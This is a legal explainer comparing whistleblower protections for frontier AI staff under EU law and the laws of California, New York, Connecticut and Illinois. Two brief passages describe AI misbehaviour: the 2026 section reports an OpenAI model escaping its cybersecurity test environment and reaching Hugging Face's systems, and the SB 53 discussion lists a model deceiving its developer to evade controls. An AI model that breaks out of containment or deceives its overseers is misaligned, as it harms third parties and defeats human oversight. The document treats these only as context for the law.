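# Whistleblower protections for frontier AI employees in EU and US state law

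## The laws, their dates and the gap they were meant to fill

Whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing or danger that they learn about through their work. Most versions forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for reporting, and let anyone punished this way go to court. Until recently no such law dealt specifically with artificial intelligence, but some now cover companies at the "frontier", meaning those that train the most capable models of the day. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to breaches of its AI regulation. California, Connecticut and Illinois have laws that specifically protect frontier AI staff. New York's frontier AI law has no such protection, but the state's general whistleblower statute is broader than most.

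Frontier AI companies test their models before anyone outside sees them, so their staff may be the only people who know that a test went badly or that a safeguard does not work. Legislators singled out these workers for that reason.

### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2024. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he had to either sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing nearly $2 million of vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. He did not sign, and OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that the law gave him little protection.

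OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the obvious law to turn to was California's general whistleblower statute, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*. It forbids employers to adopt rules or policies that stop employees from taking information to the government or to a superior, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Someone who thought a company was rushing towards a system it could not control had no violation to report, because no statute limited how fast the company could move or specified how much control it had to keep.

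On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had left the company shortly before, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*.

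Right to Warn says that broad confidentiality agreements stopped its signatories from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. It also says that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and that many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

They addressed their demands to the companies, not to legislators, and asked for four commitments:

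- no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and no withholding of vested equity as punishment for such criticism;
- a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories qualified the last demand by accepting that staff should use the anonymous route first, once an adequate one existed.

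In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body beforehand. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them, and the federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, but no break-in would have happened yet when the employee gave the warning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law one year after its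 passage, counts incidents of this kind among risks that were once hypothetical and are now documented concerns.

A legislature can close this gap by imposing new duties on AI companies, so that more of what worries employees becomes a violation they can report, or by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The EU has mostly done the first. California has done both, within limits, and New York had already done the second for workers in general.

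### The European Union: a directive and a regulation

In the EU, protection for AI whistleblowers depends on one regulation and one directive, the two main forms of EU legislation. A regulation applies directly and identically in every member state. A directive sets a result that each state must reach by writing or changing its own law.

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets "common minimum standards" for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. These include product safety, consumer protection, and the security of networks and personal data, but artificial intelligence is not listed as an area of its own. Member states may go beyond the minimum and may extend protection to areas the Directive leaves out.

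An engineer in Munich or Dublin who loses a job after making a report will sue under the German or Irish statute, because a directive does not generally give one private party rights against another. The details therefore differ from country to country, and for a long time some countries had no statute at all. The European Union set 17 December 2021 as the main deadline for national laws, with a second deadline two years later to give mid-sized employers more time to set up internal reporting channels. The European Commission has since said that it regrets the "overall very late transposition" of the Directive into national law and that it will bring proceedings against states where necessary.

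The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, places duties on companies that build or supply AI, including those that provide general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. A single sentence in Article 87, *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Because the Act is a regulation, its rules are the same across the EU, but protection for people who report breaches is set by national law.

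### California and New York: new laws beside old ones

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes duties on developers and adds whistleblower rules to the Labor Code, starting at section 1107. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. All developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", broadly those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

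SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place but adds to the violations that employees can report under it. An ordinary employee still has to point to a violation, but a company that ignores its own published safety framework now breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports this to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this growth in reportable matters as the law's major success and rates the rest of its whistleblower provisions as a partial success. Reporting a danger that breaks no rule is protected only if the person reporting is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

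New York's frontier law is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the state rewrote in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions and most of its duties for developers, but has no whistleblower section. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely". This is true of the RAISE Act, but other New York laws do protect whistleblowers.

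Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, applies to private employers in every industry. It protects an employee who reports a company practice to a supervisor or a public body if the employee has reason to think the practice breaks the law or creates a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The 2024 signatories said ordinary law lacked this protection for reporting dangers. The protection requires no minimum number of deaths and does not depend on how large a model the employer has trained. The RAISE Act expands the protection for reporting illegal practices by creating new duties that a developer can break, as SB 53 does for section 1102.5.

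Connecticut and Illinois followed California's model in 2026. Connecticut's version is in section 2 of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and Illinois's is in section 20 of *Public Act 0538*. Congress has considered several bills, the most developed of which is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025. Congress had passed none of them by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging changes to the drafts.

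### Which companies the state laws reach

All four states' frontier laws use the same two definitions. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only use, host or build on someone else's model meet neither definition.

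In California, Connecticut and Illinois, the ban on retaliation binds every frontier developer, but only large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel. A young company with a huge computing budget and little revenue could therefore be barred from retaliating against its staff without having to provide them with such a channel. The EU Directive's protection against retaliation does not depend on the employer's revenue or computing power.

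It is hard to establish who met these definitions in late 2026 because SB 53 does not provide for a public register. The commonly cited count comes from the Institute for Law & AI, which on 26 January 2026 found two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only one large one, OpenAI. That count is out of date. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the large developers under that state's law as companies with models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which adds Claude's developer, Anthropic. Google almost certainly qualifies too, since it trains models of the same class and its revenue is not in doubt. Meta probably does as well. xAI had already passed the computing threshold, and the revenue test includes companies under common control with it, which should include Elon Musk's SpaceX. These are inferences, because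 developers seldom publish how much computing a training run used.

Better evidence will come from New York and Illinois, which will each require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and will publish the names of those that have filed.

Coverage may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update both definitions. The whistleblower rules use these definitions by cross-reference, so changing them would change which workers are protected. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

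### When each law starts

SB 53 states no effective date. By default, a California statute from an ordinary session takes effect on the first of January after its enactment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so its effective date is 1 January 2026, which Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems* also reports. Connecticut's governor signed that state's act on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), and the text lists section 2 as effective on 1 October. New York's amending bill sets an effective date of 1 January 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the same date for most of the Illinois act, including its whistleblower rules.

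Under the EU's original AI Act, Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date of application, because it is not among the provisions given an earlier or later date. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, opened an online form for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. For the next eight months, the company notes, people could use the form with a promise of confidentiality but without the Directive's protection against retaliation for AI Act reports.

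| Date | Place | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53's ban on retaliation, and the internal channel at large developers |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | The Directive's protection for reports of AI Act breaches, through national law |
| 1 October 2026 | Connecticut | Ban on retaliation; large developers have until 1 January 2027 to open an internal channel |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | The RAISE Act's duties for developers; section 740 already applies |
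| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | Ban on retaliation, and the internal channel at large developers |

A New York worker who reports a serious danger in December 2026 can already rely on section 740, and the state's retaliation protections do not change on 1 January 2027. An Illinois worker who reports in December cannot yet rely on the new act and has only the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### The questions a worker faces

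Anyone thinking of making a report has to work through the same questions, in roughly this order, and has to do it separately for each law that might apply:

1. Does this law cover me, given my job, my contract and my employer?
2. Does it cover my concern, or only a broken rule, or only a danger above a certain size?
3. Whom may I tell: my manager, a regulator, a journalist?
4. What may I reveal, given the confidentiality agreements I have signed and the company's trade secrets?
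5. What can I do if the company punishes me?

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to either of the first two usually rules out protection under that law, however careful the worker is about the rest. Another law may still apply. For example, a San Francisco engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 may still be protected by section 1102.5 if there is a violation to report.

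## Who is protected

EU law protects anyone who learned of a breach through work. California protects only employees, and only those with safety duties are protected if they report a danger when no rule has been broken. New York protects employees regardless of their duties, as well as former employees and individual contractors.

### The EU: anyone who learns of a breach through work

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, covers people who acquired information about a breach "in a work-related context", in the private or the public sector. Every member state must include at least:

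- workers, including civil servants;
- self-employed people;
- shareholders, and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, including non-executive directors;
- volunteers and trainees, with or without pay;
- people who work under the direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

The same article covers people who learned of a breach in a job they have since left. It also covers people who have not yet started a job, if they learned of the breach during recruitment or contract negotiations. A candidate who learns in an interview that a company has skipped an evaluation required by the AI Act can therefore report it and claim protection.

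A person's duties do not affect whether the Directive protects them. It defines a work-related context as work activities through which people acquire information, "irrespective of the nature of those activities", and within which they could suffer retaliation for reporting it. A payroll clerk who sees an incriminating memo qualifies just as a safety researcher does. Someone who notices a violation while using a chatbot at home does not, because they have no work connection to the company.

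Article 5 of the Directive includes breaches in organisations other than the employer, if the person is or was in contact with them through work. Frontier AI developers hire outside firms to test their models, and a tester at one of these firms can report the developer's breach and claim protection if the firm then dismisses them to keep its client. The Directive's definition of retaliation includes indirect acts and does not require the employer to carry them out. On that wording, a developer that pressed the firm to remove the tester could also be retaliating.

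The Directive protects some people who have not reported anything themselves. They include "facilitators", who help someone make a report, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of their connection to the reporting person. The Directive also protects companies that the reporting person owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work, such as a consultant's own small firm. A facilitator must be an individual who helps in a work-related context, so a colleague who helps draft the report qualifies, but an advocacy organisation does not unless national law goes further.

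### California: two tiers of employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee of a frontier developer as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The developer's other employees must rely on section 1102.5 and point to a violation.

Section 1107.1(j) provides that the new rules do not "impair or limit" section 1102.5, and it specifically preserves the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53. Without that provision, a company could have argued that the legislature had given this right only to covered employees.

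Suppose a safety researcher and a product engineer at the same company both see test results suggesting that a new model could give expert help with a biological weapon, but the company has broken no rules. The researcher, as a covered employee, is protected in reporting the results to the state's Attorney General. The engineer would be protected only if the results also pointed to a violation, such as a misleading public statement about the model's risks.

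### Which jobs make someone a covered employee

SB 53 does not define being "responsible" for a risk or "addressing" it. The Institute for Law & AI sets out a broad and a narrow reading, and expects that a court may have to choose between them.

The broad reading covers a large share of a company's employees, including anyone with some responsibility for information security. The definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if this causes a loss of property, so anyone who helps keep intruders out of the company's systems is in some sense addressing that risk. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered.

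The text of SB 53 partly supports the broad reading. The act defines "critical safety incident" separately for companies' duty to report incidents to the state and for the whistleblower rules. Theft of or tampering with model weights counts under the reporting duty only if it results in death or bodily injury, while property damage or loss is enough under the whistleblower rules. Security staff therefore have a better claim to be covered employees than the first definition would suggest. The list of incidents also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, so people who build or run monitoring systems have a claim too. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally in favour of its purposes.

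The law's drafting history supports a narrower reading. Earlier drafts protected every employee, but the legislature replaced "employee" with "covered employee". That change would have almost no effect if a court read the new term to include nearly everyone. "Responsible for" also suggests an assigned duty, which an engineer who happens to discover a danger does not have.

A court would probably treat security, monitoring and incident-response staff as protected, but not someone who builds billing software. Whether it would protect the engineers who train the models is harder to predict, because their choices affect safety every day but their job descriptions may not mention safety.

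The notices that SB 53 requires may help settle whether a particular person is covered. A frontier developer must tell all covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at work, give an equivalent notice to new covered employees and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure that each acknowledges the notice. A company that chooses the annual notice has to decide who its covered employees are, so a signed acknowledgement is good evidence that the signer is one. Not receiving a notice is much weaker evidence that someone isn't covered, since the company may have put up a poster instead or taken a narrow view of who is covered.

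In the enacted whistleblower rules, the term "critical safety incident" serves only to identify covered employees, and section 1107.1(a) separately sets out what they may report. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, incorrectly reported that the four kinds of critical safety incident limit what an employee may report, so that in most cases someone must already have been hurt.

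### Contractors and relatives in California

Both tiers protect only employees, which leaves out contractors, outside advisers and non-employee board members. This is a large omission for frontier AI because companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Those contractors may know more about a model's failures than most permanent staff.

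A contractor may still legally be an employee. The Institute suggests that people who work full-time for a single company on long contracts could argue this in court. The Labor Code generally presumes that someone paid for their work is an employee unless the hiring company proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business of the same kind. There are many exceptions, including several for professional services. A red-teamer who has spent a year testing one developer's models has a reasonable argument, because testing models is arguably part of that developer's usual business. The argument is weaker for a specialist who does a two-week job for one of many clients.

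SB 53's ban on retaliation binds only frontier developers, not the outside firms that test their models. If a testing firm dismisses one of its employees for telling the Attorney General about a client's dangerous model, the employee has no claim under SB 53.

SB 53's own rules do not protect relatives either. The Institute considers this a serious deterrent in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 partly fills the gap by forbidding employers to punish their own employees for being family members of a whistleblower. That helps couples who work at the same company, but not a whistleblower whose spouse works for a competitor.

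### How the California definition narrowed

SB 1047, the California frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members, according to the Public Press. Newsom then convened an expert panel, which in June 2025 recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

An early draft of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 protected any employee of a developer, whatever their role, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for an April hearing. The committee had received no timely opposition. The bill's sponsors and their allies argued that "AI researchers and engineers will likely be the first to know" about a serious danger. Under the final law, many of those engineers are outside the tier of employees who can report such a danger.

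The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an expanded July draft that protected employees and contractors. The draft also barred developers from signing contracts that would stop safety vendors or their staff from taking concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. That rule would have helped the outside testers whom the final law leaves out.

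The Public Press traces the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the session ended. In a second analysis, published for a hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that a long list of changes, including the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections, was meant "to address opposition concerns".

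The list does not mention that most employees had also lost the right to report a catastrophic risk. The new definition appears only later, in the description of the bill's provisions. The opening summary still describes the protections as covering "employees of frontier model developers", so a legislator who read no further would not have learned of the change. The analysis also notes that the amendments had gone into print late the previous week and that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions.

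Most of what is known about the reasons comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors. Gandhi told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi believed that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Wiener could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson said the office could not name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents objected to the early whistleblower provisions, but it cited a legal exemption and released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. This is good evidence that companies wanted fewer people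 protected, but it does not establish who proposed limiting the protection by job.

Trade secrets are a weak justification for narrowing SB 53's protection to safety staff. The law protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The safety staff who kept their protection also tend to know a company's most sensitive secrets.

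The Institute's better argument is that people responsible for safety are well placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That would be a reason to give their reports more weight, but it is less clearly a reason to let a company dismiss another engineer who reports the same danger. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had backed early drafts but criticised the narrower text. The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect any employee or contractor.

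### New York: employees, former employees and individual contractors

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, as published by the New York State Senate, defines an employee as someone who "performs services for and under the control and direction of an employer" for pay. The definition includes former employees and "natural persons employed as independent contractors" who carry out work "in furtherance of an employer's business enterprise" and "who are not themselves employers". The section has no equivalent of the covered employee. An employer is any person or organisation with at least one employee, so company size does not matter.

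In California, an engineer's job description can determine whether a warning about a catastrophic danger is protected. It does not matter in New York, where the ban on retaliation applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties".

New York's whistleblower law has covered former employees and contractors only since 26 January 2022, when an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2021 took effect, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. The amendment also widened the definition of retaliation to include acts or threats that would harm a former employee's current or future employment. A company could therefore break the law by warning other AI laboratories not to hire a former employee who reported it.

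The contractor clause covers individuals but not firms, and it excludes anyone who employs others. A self-employed red-teamer qualifies if they work alone but may not if they have hired an assistant.

Section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". Staff of a testing firm are employed by that firm, so it is doubtful that the section protects their reports about dangers in a client's model. Unlike the Directive, section 740 does not expressly address this situation. It also does not cover shareholders, unpaid volunteers, job applicants, relatives, or directors who are not also employees or contractors.

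### When the worker and the company are in different places

Frontier developers have offices in several countries and employ people who work from home, so it is often unclear which law applies. A worker may also have the right to use a reporting channel but not the right to protection from dismissal, or vice versa.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people who are "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models, and sets no condition on where they live. AIWI, an advocacy group that puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers and had limited input into the channel's policies, confirms in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that someone in California can use it. However, AIWI reads EU protection against retaliation as covering only people whose contracts are "governed under EU law", which would exclude that person.

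The EU Whistleblower Directive would not normally protect an ordinary Californian employee who reports to the EU's AI Office. The Directive works through the national laws of EU member states, and if a San Francisco company dismisses a San Francisco employee, a court will normally apply American law. California law may not help either, because SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General and to federal authorities but does not list foreign regulators. The employee could therefore have no protection under either system and would have to rely on staying anonymous.

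AIWI's phrase is a simplification, because employment contracts in the EU are governed by national law, such as French or Irish law, and not by a single EU law. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets the parties choose which country's law governs the contract, but their choice cannot take away the mandatory protections of the law that would otherwise apply, which is normally that of the country where the employee habitually works. An engineer who lives in Lisbon and works from home for a San Francisco company should therefore keep Portuguese whistleblower protection even if the contract names California law.

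Rome I also provides that a temporary posting does not change the country where someone habitually works. A researcher sent from San Francisco to Dublin for three months would not normally gain Irish protection, while one who moves there permanently probably would. These conclusions follow from general rules. Courts have had little chance to test them on people who report breaches of the AI Act, because Article 87 has applied only since August 2026.

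The Institute states that California's Labor Code governs only employees whose contracts are under California law. However, the code generally forbids employers to make someone who mainly lives and works in California give up the protection of California law for disputes that arise there, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term. A researcher in San Francisco should therefore not lose SB 53's protection because a standard contract names Delaware law.

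Whether SB 53 protects staff in other states is less clear. The law requires notices for covered employees who work remotely, but does not specify whether this includes people outside California. The requirement is weak evidence that the legislature meant to protect staff outside California.

Section 740 allows an employee to sue in the county where the retaliation happened, where the employee lives, or where the employer has its principal place of business. This provision only determines which county's court can hear a case to which section 740 already applies. It does not settle whether the section protects people who work outside New York, such as someone who works from home in New Jersey for a Manhattan company.

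### Six workers

The table shows how all three systems apply to six people. In each column, the entries for the contract red-teamer and the former employee are for someone who works, or worked, in that jurisdiction.

| Worker | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher in San Francisco | May use the AI Office's channel, but generally has no protection from dismissal | Yes, as a covered employee, for catastrophic risks and violations | No |
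| Product engineer in San Francisco | May use the AI Office's channel, but generally has no protection from dismissal | Yes for violations, under section 1102.5; probably not for catastrophic risks | No |
| Self-employed contract red-teamer | Yes | No, unless legally an employee | Yes, if not also an employer |
| Former employee who reports after leaving | Yes, for information acquired through the job | Doubtful | Yes |
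| Researcher in Paris employed by a French subsidiary | Yes, under French law | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Engineer in New York | May use the AI Office's channel, but generally has no protection from dismissal | Probably not, but arguable if the contract is under California law | Yes, whatever their duties |

California's SB 53 may not protect **former employees**, because it refers only to "an employee". An employee dismissed for making a report has a straightforward claim, but someone who resigns, reports a month later and then faces a threat to their vested equity has a much weaker one. Daniel Kokotajlo faced a similar threat when he left OpenAI. Section 1102.5 forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report made in an earlier job, but it does not stop the old employer from doing so.

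The **researcher in Paris** has the clearest protection of the six, even if the American parent company committed the breach. The parent is another organisation the researcher has contact with through work, so information about its breaches qualifies. Reporting to the AI Office does not weaken this protection, because Article 6 of the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies as fully as those who report to national authorities. SB 53 is unlikely to add anything, because it binds the company that trained the model, and the researcher's employer is a separate French company.

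An engineer in New York and a product engineer in San Francisco may work on the same team and see the same worrying test result. If the result reveals a substantial and specific danger to public safety, the New York engineer is protected when reporting it to a supervisor, even without identifying a broken rule, while the San Francisco engineer probably has to identify a violation first.

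## Which AI Act breaches can be reported with protection in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report an infringement of any part of the AI Act. They do not need proof, and they remain protected if they are wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds for their belief. The Directive does not protect reports of dangers that involve no breach of the rules, although some member states' laws do. The hardest cases concern unreleased models, because the AI Act exempts most testing before release.

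### How Article 87 extends the Directive

Article 87, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. It does not distinguish between chapters, so an employee can report a breach of model developers' duties, a chatbot that does not tell users they are dealing with a machine, or a banned practice such as a system that manipulates people in harmful ways. The reason given in Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172* reproduces, is that people who report infringements of the Act should be protected under EU law. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create rights.

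In a statement in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the European Commission limits protection to reports about infringements of the Act "from 2 August 2026 onwards". The date could refer to the report or to the infringement. It more naturally refers to the report, because Article 87 governs reporting and model developers' duties began a year earlier. Someone who reports in December 2026 that a company skipped a required evaluation in March should therefore qualify for protection.

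Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive without amending it, which is unusual. Article 2 of the Directive covers, among other things, breaches of the EU laws listed in its Annex, and a new law normally joins that list by amending the Directive, as the EU's Digital Markets Act did in 2022. The AI Act is not among the six amending laws named in the EU's consolidated text of the Directive from December 2024, and its full title does not include the Directive among the nine laws it amends.

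This makes little difference in EU law, because a regulation can extend a directive's reach just as an annex can. It matters more in national law, which workers rely on in court, because a national statute that copied the Directive's list may not include the AI Act.

### Germany, France, Ireland and the Netherlands

Germany's whistleblower statute defines its scope by a list. DRK Alfeld's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, a copy of the statute before its latest amendment, shows how the list begins:

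- violations that are criminal offences;
- violations that carry an administrative fine, if the rule protects life, limb, health or the rights of employees;
- other breaches of German and EU law in named fields, starting with money laundering.

Germany added AI Act breaches to its list of reportable breaches with effect from 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 began to apply. Its implementing law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), inserts them as a new item 10, so an engineer in Munich doesn't have to argue that the AI Act fits under another item. The government's explanation of the bill, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4594*, describes the changes to existing statutes, including this one, as required.

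The laws of France, Ireland and the Netherlands are broader, and on their wording AI Act breaches fall within them without an amendment:

- **France** protects people who report in good faith a violation of EU law of any kind, or a threat or harm to the public interest.
- **Ireland's** Protected Disclosures Act covers a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation, and danger to the health or safety of any individual.
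- **The Netherlands** defines breaches of EU law by reference to the Directive's own scope, which leaves some doubt about the AI Act. However, its statute separately covers violations of legal rules and dangers to public health or personal safety, if the public interest is at stake.

It therefore matters little whether these three countries have also added the AI Act by name.

A worker has a harder case in a country that uses a list and has not updated it. National courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, so a judge might read an existing item on the list, such as product safety, as covering the AI Act. The worker could also rely on Article 87 directly, since a regulation binds private companies as well as governments. The employer would reply that Article 87 only refers to the Directive, which does not bind employers by itself. It is hard to predict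 which side would win.

### Whether product-safety law already covered these breaches

AIWI argued in November 2025 that the Directive already covered AI Act breaches, because the Directive covers product safety and the AI Act is a product-safety law. If so, people who reported breaches before August 2026 had protection, and an outdated national list would matter less. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, takes the more cautious view that the existing rules may cover certain AI-related concerns.

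The description has some merit, since the Deutscher Bundestag document also classifies the AI Act as product regulation and places it within the EU's general system for checking products on the market.

Under Article 2 of the Directive, however, a breach must both concern a listed area, such as product safety, and fall within the scope of a law named in the Annex. For most manufactured goods, the Annex refers to lists in the EU's market surveillance regulation, and the AI Act did not amend those lists to include itself. AIWI could reply that the AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems. But this argument is weakest for frontier developers' main duties, which concern general-purpose models. The Act treats models separately from systems and gives the AI Office its own powers over models.

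A better argument rests on another part of Article 2, which covers "breaches relating to the internal market" without referring to the Annex. Article 1 of the AI Act lists improving the internal market as one of the Act's purposes. The objection is that many EU laws share this purpose, so if it were enough to bring a law within Article 2, the EU would hardly have needed to list product laws in the Annex.

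The EU institutions have not accepted either argument. The Commission's position was that the Directive would not automatically protect AI Act reports before 2 August 2026 (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Article 87 would also have been unnecessary if the Directive already applied. AIWI's general claim is therefore probably wrong.

Koch's narrower claim is right, and the Commission accepts it. The same conduct can break both the AI Act and a law that the Directive already covers, such as one on consumer protection, privacy or information security. If a developer trains a model on customers' private messages without a lawful basis, an employee can report that as a breach of data protection law, whether or not the AI Act applies. Anyone unsure whether the AI Act applies should check whether the same conduct also breaks one of these other laws.

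### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a "digital omnibus", a law that changes several others. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not amend Article 87 of the AI Act or the Whistleblower Directive.

The omnibus did change some of the duties that a company can breach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that duties for many high-risk systems, including AI for screening job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, an employee who reports a company for ignoring those duties is not reporting an AI Act breach. The omnibus also banned more practices, which gives employees more to report.

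Neither change affects the main duties of frontier developers. These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply.

### What counts as a breach

Article 5 of the Directive defines breaches as acts or omissions that are unlawful, or that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. The second part covers companies that comply with a rule's wording while evading its purpose. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A company might divide the work between two subsidiaries so that neither exceeds the threshold. Even if the arrangement were arguably lawful, an employee could report it as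 a breach because it defeats the threshold's purpose.

The Directive also defines the information that people can report. It includes:

- reasonable suspicions, as well as direct knowledge;
- breaches that have not happened yet but are "very likely to occur";
- attempts to conceal a breach.

An employee can therefore report before any harm, or even the breach itself, has occurred. If a company has scheduled a release for Friday and cancelled the evaluation that the AI Act requires, an employee can report this on Wednesday. But "very likely" is a demanding standard. A worry that managers might breach the Act with next year's model would not meet it unless the employee had seen something like a plan or an instruction to do so.

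### How sure the worker must be

To qualify for protection under Article 6 of the Directive, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of the report, that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. They must also use one of the reporting routes the Directive allows.

The first belief concerns facts. Suppose an engineer finds no record of a required evaluation, asks the team responsible, gets no answer and reports that the company skipped it. If it later emerges that another office ran the evaluation, the engineer is still protected. They would not be protected if they had made the story up or had already seen the results. According to the Directive's recitals, the employee's motives don't matter either, so a company cannot defeat a claim by showing that the employee bore a grudge.

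The second belief, which concerns law, matters a great deal for AI because much of the AI Act is new and even specialists disagree about what it covers. An employee who reasonably thought the Act applied is protected even if a court later decides it did not. Germany's statute contains the same rule.

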